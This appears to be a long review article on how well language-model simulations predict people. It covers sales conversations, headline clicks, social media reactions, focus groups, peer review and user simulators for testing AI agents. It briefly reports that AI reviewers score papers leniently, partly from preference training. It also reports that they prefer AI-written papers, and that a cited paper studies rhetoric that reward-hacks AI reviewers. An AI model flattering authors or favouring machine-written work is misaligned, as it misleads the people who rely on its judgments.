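People can say they would buy a toothpaste without spending anything, so a simulation that perfectly matches a purchase-intent survey might still not predict sales. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used messages from parents who were deciding whether to spend their own money on a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parents were talking to an AI sales agent, and 793 of the 2,790 conversations ended in a verified payment.

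Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each. At each point, a Claude model received the conversation so far and the parent's profile, and wrote the parent's next message. Another model then rated both the real and the simulated message on a five-stage scale: resisting (0), exploring, engaging, considering and deciding (4).

Among parents who never bought, 25% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 14% of the simulated ones. The share who seemed to be considering a purchase was 22% in the real messages and 40% in the simulated ones. Where one parent had written "Busy," the simulated parent wrote "How much?" The share of messages at the deciding stage was 4% in both cases, so the simulation didn't produce extra sales.

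The difference was largest after the agent made a sales pitch. Real parents seemed to be considering a purchase 45% of the time, and simulated ones 75% of the time. A company that tested its sales pitch on the simulation would think the pitch worked much better than it does.

Chen mainly claims that the error is concentrated among people who don't buy. On the five-stage scale, simulated messages were 0.40 stages too far along for eventual non-buyers and 0.09 for buyers. Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient, or give perfunctory replies. The errors became +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, so the gap between the groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

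That conclusion doesn't follow, because even an ideal simulation would show such a gap. Suppose 100 parents have had identical conversations so far. Fifty of them now write "busy" (stage 0) and never buy, while the other fifty ask about the price (stage 3) and later pay. Their conversations so far don't show who will pay, so an ideal simulation would write "busy" half the time and ask about the price half the time for every parent, for an average stage of 1.5. That average is 1.5 stages too high for non-buyers and 1.5 too low for buyers, even though the simulation's probabilities are exactly right.

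The average error over all customers is a fairer test. The instruction reduces that error from about +0.31 stages to +0.02 when the two groups are weighted by their share of the 2,790 conversations. The simulated parents were clearly too interested by default, but the instruction may have helped much more than Chen acknowledges. The study covers only one service, and a language model did all the classifying, so both findings need repeating elsewhere.

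### Predicting clicks

Headline tests provide cleaner evidence about behavior, because a website can show randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and count the clicks. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of these tests between 2013 and 2015. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, took 2,892 pairs of headlines with a clear winner and asked several models to pick the winner, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They also trained models on the clicks from earlier tests.

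| Model | Winner picked correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Simple text classifier trained on clicks | about 75% |
| Qwen3-0.6B trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Training on clicks mattered more than model size. After this training, Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points. Showing a large model examples did not make up for a lack of training. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got only 71.2% right even with the ten most similar solved pairs in its prompt.

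Some of the mistakes were systematic. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose, but the untrained Qwen3-8B tended to pick them. It did so even when Jung and An asked which headline had received more clicks instead of asking it to answer as a reader, so the reader prompt wasn't the only cause. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted that question marks hurt but underestimated by how much.

Jung and An never asked people which headlines they would click, so this result doesn't quite show the gap they describe between what people say and what they do. Readers might predict their own clicks as badly as the untrained model does, in which case the model could simulate a survey well and still be a bad guide for an editor.

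The trained model's 86.5% accuracy applies only to pairs of headlines with a clear winner. It picked the best of all the headlines tested on an article, about four on average, 46% of the time. It was also trained on clicks from one website's readers more than a decade ago, so a publisher today would need its own click data.

The benefit of training also depended on the behavior being predicted. For likes on 200 new short videos, a trained model that was also given text from the video frames was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% for a prompted model. For clicks on news stories, training a model and prompting Sonnet with the reader's history both predicted the right story about 38% of the time, compared with 22% by chance. No method predicted how long people would watch a video much better than chance.

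Jung and An also cite a study in which a panel of ten personas ranked Upworthy headlines less accurately than a single prompt about a generic reader did. Personas made the ranking much better in the Colgate study, but the Upworthy result means a company can't assume that adding them will help.

### Likes, dislikes and no reaction

*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* (Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated people could predict how particular individuals would respond to posts. The researchers showed 56 posts about politics, entertainment and everyday life to 1,511 Serbian adults, who said whether they would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore each one. The researchers then had 27 models predict each person's reactions from that person's demographics, attitudes or both.

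The simulated people reacted too often. They ignored 17% of the posts and disliked 36%, while real people ignored 30% and disliked 20%. This resembles what happened with the matchmaking customers, though it isn't positivity bias. Someone who scrolls past a post or stops replying to a salesperson leaves little text behind for a model to learn from.

The headline accuracy of 71% is lower than the score of about 79% from always predicting no reaction. That baseline is high because the measure counts each of the five reactions separately, and most of them are rare. The researchers therefore ran a second test with only likes and dislikes. GPT-5.2 was right 67% of the time, slightly less than the 70% from always predicting a like.

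As with the digital twins, correlation is more informative than accuracy here. GPT-5.2 scored 0.29 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation measure for yes-or-no answers, so it could predict to some extent who would like what. Adding people's attitudes to their demographics made almost no difference. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored higher, at 0.36, but it had been trained on the same people's reactions to other posts, while GPT-5.2 had seen none of them. A company without past reactions couldn't train such a classifier.

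The human reactions in this study came from a survey, so the study only tested predictions of what people say they would do. The simulated people might be even less accurate on a real feed, where ignoring a post takes no effort.

### What a group adds

A focus group brings together six to ten people, usually for up to two hours, to discuss a product, a policy or an advertisement. Political campaigns began simulating focus groups early. In Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023), a campaign strategist reported that synthetic swing voters and Trump supporters gave answers "indistinguishable from real people". This is a weak test, because an answer can sound real without matching what voters would say.

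It also leaves out the main reason for putting people in a room together. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) argue that a focus group shows how people arrive at their opinions. Participants challenge each other's arguments, pick up or reject each other's phrases and work out what counts as common sense. Some who thought they had nothing to say about a subject find during the discussion that they do. A campaign can learn from a focus group that a slogan loses its appeal as soon as one person mocks it, which separate interviews might never reveal.

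The same interaction can also distort the results. One confident speaker may dominate, and others may hide unpopular views or talk each other into more extreme ones. Simulation has an advantage here because a researcher can rerun the same group with a less domineering participant or a stricter moderator and see what changes. However, real people might not change in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that simulated groups lack the disagreement and surprise that make real ones useful. In a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, described by Novelli and colleagues, simulated participants offered generalized or stereotyped views and often repeated each other. Running more sessions soon stopped producing new ideas. In another 2024 study, by Taubenfeld and colleagues, simulated partisans in political debates drifted toward the model's usual views instead of behaving like real opponents. Both studies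 used older models, so newer ones may do better.

Novelli told Karpas that language models are good at average behavior but poor at outliers. The weakness with outliers matters more in a focus group than in a survey, because one unusual person can change the whole conversation in a group of eight but barely changes a percentage based on a thousand respondents.

Simulated participants may also sound too much alike. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tested whether a classifier could identify the model and the persona behind posts by 4,509 simulated people. From writing style alone, the classifier scored 0.74 out of 1 for the model but only 0.22 for the persona. The personas differed mainly in what they wrote about. Eight personas running on one model would therefore probably raise different subjects in much the same voice. Using several models would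 make the styles more varied, though not necessarily in the ways that voters vary.

### When a campaign might use one

Novelli and colleagues set out conditions for political parties, starting with the purpose of the focus group. If a party wants to understand how voters make sense of an issue, they say it needs real people, however little is at stake. If it wants to compare messages or stress-test a strategy, a simulation may help. How much human evidence the party then needs depends on the damage a mistake could do:

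| Purpose | What Novelli and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Understanding how voters form and defend their views | A human focus group, with AI only assisting |
| Comparing messages for internal brainstorming | Prompted personas, or personas based on real data |
| Comparing messages for limited, reversible decisions | Personas based on real data, preferably with a quick check against people |
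| Comparing messages for paid advertising or voter targeting | A simulation checked against people to decide what to test, then human groups or experiments before launch |

They give the example of a party with three messages for swing voters. The party first uses personas based on past surveys to drop the message that generates little interest, then runs three live focus groups before investing in the other two. Maier and colleagues propose much the same screening for products, and this approach fits the evidence that models rank messages better than they predict the size of their effects.

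The recommendations come from a review of the literature, and nobody has tested whether parties that follow them make better decisions. They assume that personas become more trustworthy as they include more real data. The Columbia studies cast doubt on this, since digital twins built from hundreds of personal answers were hardly more accurate than ones built from demographics. A party deciding on a new message would learn more from checking the simulation against human reactions to similar messages than from adding detail to its personas.

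Human focus groups can be unrepresentative too. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that they have tended to leave out both the poor and the rich and include too many educated, middle-class white people. A simulation can include people who would never attend a focus group, but their simulated views depend on the model's training data. Stromer-Galley thinks the online text used to train AI models is even less representative of the public than existing panels are.

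Novelli and colleagues also worry that party strategists who can always get a simulated answer within hours may lose the skill of interpreting a real discussion, such as telling polite agreement from enthusiasm. Because simulations are cheap, one faction could also keep running them until it gets the result it wants, which the researchers call "results shopping." A party could make this harder by fixing the prompts and the number of runs in advance and letting rival factions see every transcript.

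## Simulated peer reviewers

An author can ask a language model to review a paper before submitting it to a journal or conference. Human reviews are slow. In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng describe a student whose paper was rejected six times in three years and who waited about six months for each round of comments. The student's experience led them to build a free tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

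A paper's author may want to predict which points the real reviewers will raise, what scores they will give, or whether the paper will be accepted. Models predict some of these much better than others. Researchers can test all three predictions against data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, because it publishes reviews and scores for both rejected and accepted papers.

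### How much human reviewers agree

Human reviewers disagree so often that no simulation could predict their decisions reliably. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the 2014 program chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, describes how the conference sent about 170 of its 1,678 submissions that year to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that when NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the two committees reached different decisions on 23% of 882 papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, much as in 2014.

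The 23% disagreement rate makes the committees look more consistent than they were. They accepted only about 23% of papers, so predicting rejection every time would have been right 77% of the time, as often as a second committee. The committees agreed least on which papers were best. One chose 29 papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

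Individual reviewers agree less than committees do, because averaging smooths out some of the differences between a committee's members. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.58. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between two individual reviewers of the same paper at ICLR 2026. Jiang and Ng found 0.41 in a sample from ICLR 2025. The 2026 scores are from before the reviewers discussed the papers, which may explain part of the gap.

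### Do models raise the same points?

The first large test was Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* They had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions. GPT-4 then listed the criticisms in each human and simulated review, and matched points that meant the same thing. It rated each match from 5 to 10 for similarity, and the researchers kept only those rated 7 or higher. If $A$ and $B$ are the points in two reviews, the overlap is the share of points in $A$ that also appear in $B$:

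$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

When Liang and colleagues compared two human reviewers, they limited the first reviewer's points to the number GPT-4 had made about the same paper.

| | GPT-4 and one human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* journals | 30.9% | 28.6% |
| ICLR, all papers | 39.2% | 35.3% |
| ICLR, rejected papers | 47.1% | 43.8% |

GPT-4 gave more than generic advice. When the researchers compared its comments on one paper with human reviews of another, the overlap fell to 0.4% for the journals, where both papers came from the same field, and to 3.9% for ICLR, where both came from the same year.

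These percentages measure how many of GPT-4's points at least one human reviewer also made. At ICLR the figure was 77%, so most of GPT-4's warnings were worth taking seriously. But an author preparing for real reviews cares more about how many of the reviewers' points GPT-4 anticipates. It raised only 15% of the points made by a single reviewer and 39% of those made by three or more, so it was much better at anticipating common complaints than unusual ones.

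Newer models find more of the weaknesses that human reviewers raise, partly because they write longer reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, using the versions the reviewers had seen because later revisions might already fix the problems. GPT-5 found 52% of the weaknesses raised by the human reviewers, while one human reviewer found 27% of those raised by the others. But GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human ones 454. When the researchers limited each review to the number of weaknesses a human typically raises, GPT-5 did about as well as another human. Authors may not mind the longer reviews, but they have to work out which of some 36 concerns matter.

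Two reviewers can also comment on the same part of a paper but make different criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) counts two reviewers who both criticize a figure as agreeing only if they object to the same thing, such as missing error bars. The study covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, compared with 26% for another human. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time. Simulated reviews are therefore better at predicting which parts of a paper human reviewers will comment on than at predicting their specific criticisms.

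Using several models helps less than one would expect from the number of reviews, because the reviews overlap. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. These figures are lower than the coverage figures because they compare every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other.

Models also differ from people in what they emphasize. GPT-4 was about 11 times less likely than human reviewers to comment on novelty. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers and found that nearly all the models criticized unclear writing less than the humans did. The share of criticisms about clarity was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for human reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and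 Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) found that models more often asked for comparisons with existing methods, while people more often raised concerns about computing costs.

### Useful without being predictive

A criticism can help an author even if no human reviewer would have made it. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms, without treating either the human or the AI reviews as the right answer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. They rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. On correctness alone, GPT-5.2 did worse than the best human reviewer, at 86% compared with 92%.

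The largest real-world trial had similar results. AAAI, a major AI conference, added one clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the people overseeing them. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. Among reviewers and overseers, 47% agreed that the AI review found something a human would have had trouble catching, but 49% agreed that it missed something a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

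People who chose to answer the survey may have had stronger views than those who didn't. The organizers also left scores and recommendations out of the AI reviews, which was probably wise given how models score papers, so the pilot can't show whether AI scores match human ones.

### Generous scores

Fichtl and colleagues' three models gave much higher scores than people did, especially to rejected papers:

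| Average score | Rejected papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

GPT-5 gave papers that the conference rejected an average score of 6.4, which an author might find encouraging. Llama 4 and Qwen3 hardly distinguished between accepted and rejected papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes the same problem in two other models. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. When given only the text, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

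Scores this compressed automatically favor weak papers. A reviewer who gives everything a 7 scores a paper that deserves a 3 four points too high and one that deserves an 8 one point too low. Chance can exaggerate the pattern, because papers with low human scores include some that happened to get harsh reviewers.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) avoided this problem by using one human review to sort papers by quality and the others to make the comparison. The leniency remained. Almost all of GPT-4o's average scores fell between 6 and 7, whatever the paper's quality. For ICLR 2025 papers written without much AI help, its scores were 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers' overall, but only 0.7 points higher for accepted papers. Preference training probably contributes to this leniency, since it rewards models for answers that people like.

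Human reviewers who use AI are much less lenient than a model working alone. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI help. Those reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same papers. When an AI-assisted review and a human one gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. The difference is small, but borderline papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one.

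Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use AI may already be more lenient or more hurried. NeurIPS designed an experiment for its 2026 conference that could separate the effect of AI from such differences between reviewers. For each paper, it randomly assigns reviewers to work alone or to have access to a model with either minimal or more structured guidance.

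### Harsh scores

A sterner prompt can easily reverse the bias. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), five models reviewed 120 ICLR papers under a standard prompt and a strict one. All five scored above the human average with the standard prompt, but three scored below it with the strict one. Two of the models show how much the prompt changed the scores and how little it changed the ranking:

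| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, difference from human average | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, rank correlation with humans | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, difference from human average | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, rank correlation with humans | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The strict prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's scores by about two points without making it any better at telling good papers from bad ones. If an author gets a 6 from one prompt and a 4 from the other, the difference is mostly due to the prompts.

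Some newer models review fairly harshly without a special prompt. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did, while Llama-3.3-70B scored NeurIPS papers 2.4 points higher. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.4, Claude and the human reviewers all gave rejected papers a median score of 4, while Gemini gave them a median of 6. GPT-5.4 and Claude also scored the papers chosen for talks lower than the human reviewers did.

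An older Gemini model was also the most generous of three AI reviewers at a conference for AI-written research, described in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). The model called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless". Its scores differed from those of human experts by an average of 2.73 points, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5. The organizers had tuned the reviewers' instructions on past ICLR papers to improve the correlation with human scores, but correlation does not measure whether the scores are too high.

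The same model can even be lenient in one role and harsh in another. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the human reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked it to make the final decisions. It accepted 19% of the papers, while the conference had accepted 46.5%. The conference had also accepted every paper that GPT-4o accepted, so the model was ordering papers sensibly but its threshold for acceptance was too high. The researchers suggest that it may not account for how people use the scale in practice. An 8 officially means only "accept", but reviewers treat it as very good.

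### How informative is the score?

The evidence on ranking is more encouraging. GPT-5's scores in Fichtl and colleagues' study had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average human score, though Llama 4 and Qwen3 were close to zero. To judge the 0.60, one needs to know how well another human reviewer would do. If two single reviewers correlate at $r$, one reviewer's expected correlation with the average of $k$ others is

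$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

The expected correlation between one human reviewer's score and the average of four others is 0.29 if the correlation $r$ between two reviewers is 0.18, as at ICLR 2026, and 0.55 if $r$ is 0.41, as in Jiang and Ng's sample. GPT-5 therefore seems at least as informative as one more human reviewer, but with only 50 papers, its true correlation could easily be as low as 0.4.

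Jiang and Ng's tool rates a paper on seven qualities, such as originality and clarity, and combines the ratings using weights fitted to the human scores of 150 ICLR 2025 submissions. On 147 other submissions, its score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Matching one human is a real achievement, but as with the split samples of shoppers, the ceiling is higher, here $\sqrt{0.41}$, or about 0.64.

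Other measures can make a model look better than it is. The accuracy measure that Peng and colleagues used for digital twins favors reviewers who give scores near the average. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 0.882 in *Style over Substance?* (2026) and human reviewers got 0.835, so Claude appears to agree with human reviewers more closely than they agree with each other. If scores vary as much as in Fichtl and colleagues' sample and two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.18, human reviewers should get about 0.84, very close to the actual 0.835. A reviewer who gave every paper the average score, without reading any of them, would get about 0.90, which is higher than Claude's result.

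Some of the human scores used to test simulated reviewers may come from AI. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that AI wrote about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews in full. Because models agree with each other more than people do, these reviews could make simulated reviewers look better at predicting human opinion than they are. The predictions are still useful to an author, since models will also write some of the real reviews.

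### From score to decision

Claude's scores partly predicted which papers were accepted. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude gave the accepted paper the higher score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 75% for Jiang and Ng's tool and 84% for a single human score, but the human score had an unfair advantage because it helped determine the decision.

The 71% figure is of limited use to an author deciding what to submit. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's data imply that ICLR 2026 accepted about 39% of the papers that stayed in the process. If Claude's scores follow a bell curve among both accepted and rejected papers, a paper in the top half of Claude's ranking would have about a 53% chance of acceptance, and one in the bottom half about 25%. That difference might affect which of two papers an author submits first, but it doesn't reliably predict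 whether either will be accepted.

Models do worse on finer distinctions. None of the three models Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested gave significantly higher scores to papers chosen for talks than to those accepted only as posters, though human reviewers did. But the comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers became talks. People also find this distinction hard, as the NeurIPS committees could hardly agree on which papers to highlight.

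### What an author can use

A simulated review is most useful as a list of possible problems for the author to check against the paper. Asking about one kind of problem at a time seems to help. Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers and found that AAAI's system, which examines a paper in several stages, caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Models differ most from people in judging novelty and clarity, so a colleague's opinion on those is still worth having.

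The score means little by itself. It is more useful if the author runs the same model and prompt on several papers with known outcomes from the same conference and sees where the new paper falls among them. Even then, the comparison may not hold for another field or journal.

Revising a paper until the model gives it a higher score is riskier. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers preferred AI-written papers to human-written ones on the same topic in 66% of comparisons and the human-written ones in 26%. Sharma and colleagues found little sign of such favoritism in real submissions once they accounted for quality, but the submitters had mostly used AI to help with their writing, not to write whole papers. An author who has a model rewrite a paper and then rescore it can't tell whether the paper has improved or has only gained features that the model scores highly.

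A simulated review can't settle whether to give up on a borderline paper. Even real reviews can't fully settle it, since a second NeurIPS committee accepted about 15% of the papers the first had rejected.

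## Simulated customers used to test AI agents

Companies use simulated customers to test AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by looking things up and making changes in other software. For example, before an airline lets an agent rebook flights, it wants to see the agent handle thousands of requests, so it has a second model, called a user simulator, play the customer. Because the simulator and the agent are in conversation, the simulator's mistakes also change what the agent does next, whereas a bad simulated review doesn't change the paper being reviewed.

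One widely used test, τ-bench, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The simulated customer gets a description of what the customer wants, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent gets the company's policies and access to its database. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct state, and the agent's score is the share of tasks it passes.

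In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 US adults online to play the customer in all 165 tasks in the test. The participants were split into three separate groups, so each task had three human conversations. The researchers then had 31 models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any consistent difference in its success comes from the customer. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

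### How simulated customers behave

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and mentioned that it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message and thanked the agent. GPT-4o needed three turns, compared with eight for the person.

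Zhou and colleagues measured such differences along four dimensions, mostly by searching the customers' messages for certain words and patterns. The first is communication style. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people.

The second dimension is how much information customers give and how early. On a subset of 50 tasks, people used 32% of their words in their first two messages and GPT-5-mini used 43%. An agent that gets the details early never has to work out what is missing.

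The third, clarification, covers questions, doubts and pushback. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear. The fourth is how customers react when something goes wrong. People made more accusations, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. GPT-4o changed approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

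### The index

To score each behavior, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

The score is 100 if the rates are equal and 0 if only one side ever shows the behavior. GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, on politeness. Averaging the behavior scores within each dimension gives four dimension scores.

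A fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds on the same kinds of tasks with simulated customers as with human ones. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and find the gap between the agent's two success rates at each level. The score, called the expected calibration error, is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks at each level.

The sixth score compares participants' opinions of the agent with models' opinions. After each conversation, participants said whether the task had succeeded, how efficient the agent was, whether it asked too many questions and how much effort its questions took to answer. They also rated how human-like the agent felt, how smoothly the conversation went and the agent's overall performance, and said whether they would use it again. Models answered the same questions about the same conversations, and the score is based on the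 mean absolute error between the two sets of answers.

The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six:

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 38.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 73.5 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 43.6 |
| Agent's success (100 minus calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
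| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 68.8 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **61.9** |

The scores for people come from comparing the three groups with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. More capable models were not reliably better. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro (61.7) did much worse than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (74.7).

The human score of 97.4 for ratings looks too high. It implies an average gap of only 2.6% of the scale, so people who had separate conversations would have to give identical answers about nine times out of ten. The score may have been calculated from the groups' average ratings instead of individual ones. In that case, up to four of the 17 points between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people could come from an unfair comparison.

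A high index also doesn't mean a simulator gives the right success rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's writing was very unlike a person's, yet its calibration error of 8.6 points was almost as low as the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a much higher index (73.5) but a calibration error of 17.2 points. For a company that wants to know how often its agent will succeed, the calibration error is much more useful than the index.

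### Do simulated customers make the test too easy?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode." Agents succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. With the most favorable simulator, their success rate was 14 points higher, a gap that is too large to be chance but isn't typical. The gap in overall success can't exceed the calibration error, which was below 14 points for 21 of the 27 general-purpose models, so their gaps were also smaller than 14 points.

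The proposed reason, that simulated customers volunteer information and stay cooperative, is plausible but unproven. If it fully explained the distortion in the success rate, the simulators that behave least like people should cause the most distortion, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clear exception.

Newer simulators may inflate success even more. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4 to 84.4% of the time when three recent commercial models played the customers, compared with 63.6% with people. But Zhou and colleagues got the same human figure with a GPT-5.2 agent. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the roughly 20-point gap comes from a better agent.

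A low success rate also doesn't show that a simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialized simulators that had been fine-tuned to behave like users or people, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with humans. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think these small models struggled to follow the task instructions.

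An agent can also have the same success rate with two simulators but fail for different reasons with each. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only about 25% of the failures with people, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might miss that it can't cope with a confused customer.

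More human-like simulators don't necessarily solve this. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compared several methods on a related benchmark, and the methods that imitated people better often did worse at reproducing who caused the failures.

### Generous ratings, except on success

Some developers also use a model to rate the agent after the conversation. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with those of human participants. One question asked whether the agent felt human-like, with the options "no," "partially" and "yes." GPT-5.1's average answer was 1.11 steps higher than the participants', more than half the scale. Its rating for willingness to use the agent again was 0.83 steps higher than theirs on a five-step scale, and its overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale.

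But GPT-5.1 rated task success slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points. The positivity bias therefore applied to the experience of talking to the agent, and subtracting a fixed amount from all the ratings would push the success ratings further below people's.

The benchmark's program checks whether the agent made the correct changes to the database, not whether the customer was satisfied. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Both judgments can be wrong, because a customer can't see that the agent sent a refund to the wrong card, and the program doesn't measure whether the customer found the conversation exhausting. The agent's success rate of 63.6% may therefore be quite different from how often it would please customers.

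### Telling the simulator to be more difficult

The obvious remedy for simulators that are too polite and forthcoming is to instruct them not to be. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
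| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words used in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| **Index** | – | **70.9** | **64.6** |

Politeness and early disclosure moved toward the human level. Uncertainty went past it, and the simulator expressed less emotion than before even though it was prompted to show frustration. Overall, the index fell by 6.3 points.

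Nearly all of this fall came from the scores for error reactions and the agent's success, and both are unreliable here. Emotion is so rare that a drop from 1.3% to 0.7% of turns, probably only a few messages, lowers its Dice score from 100 to 70. The calibration error varies too much with so few tasks. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini's error was 18 points on these 50 tasks but only about 10 on all 165. The experiment does show that making a simulator's conversational style more realistic doesn't necessarily make the agent's success rate more realistic. But it is weak evidence that prompting makes simulators worse, and Zhou and colleagues call it a small initial experiment.

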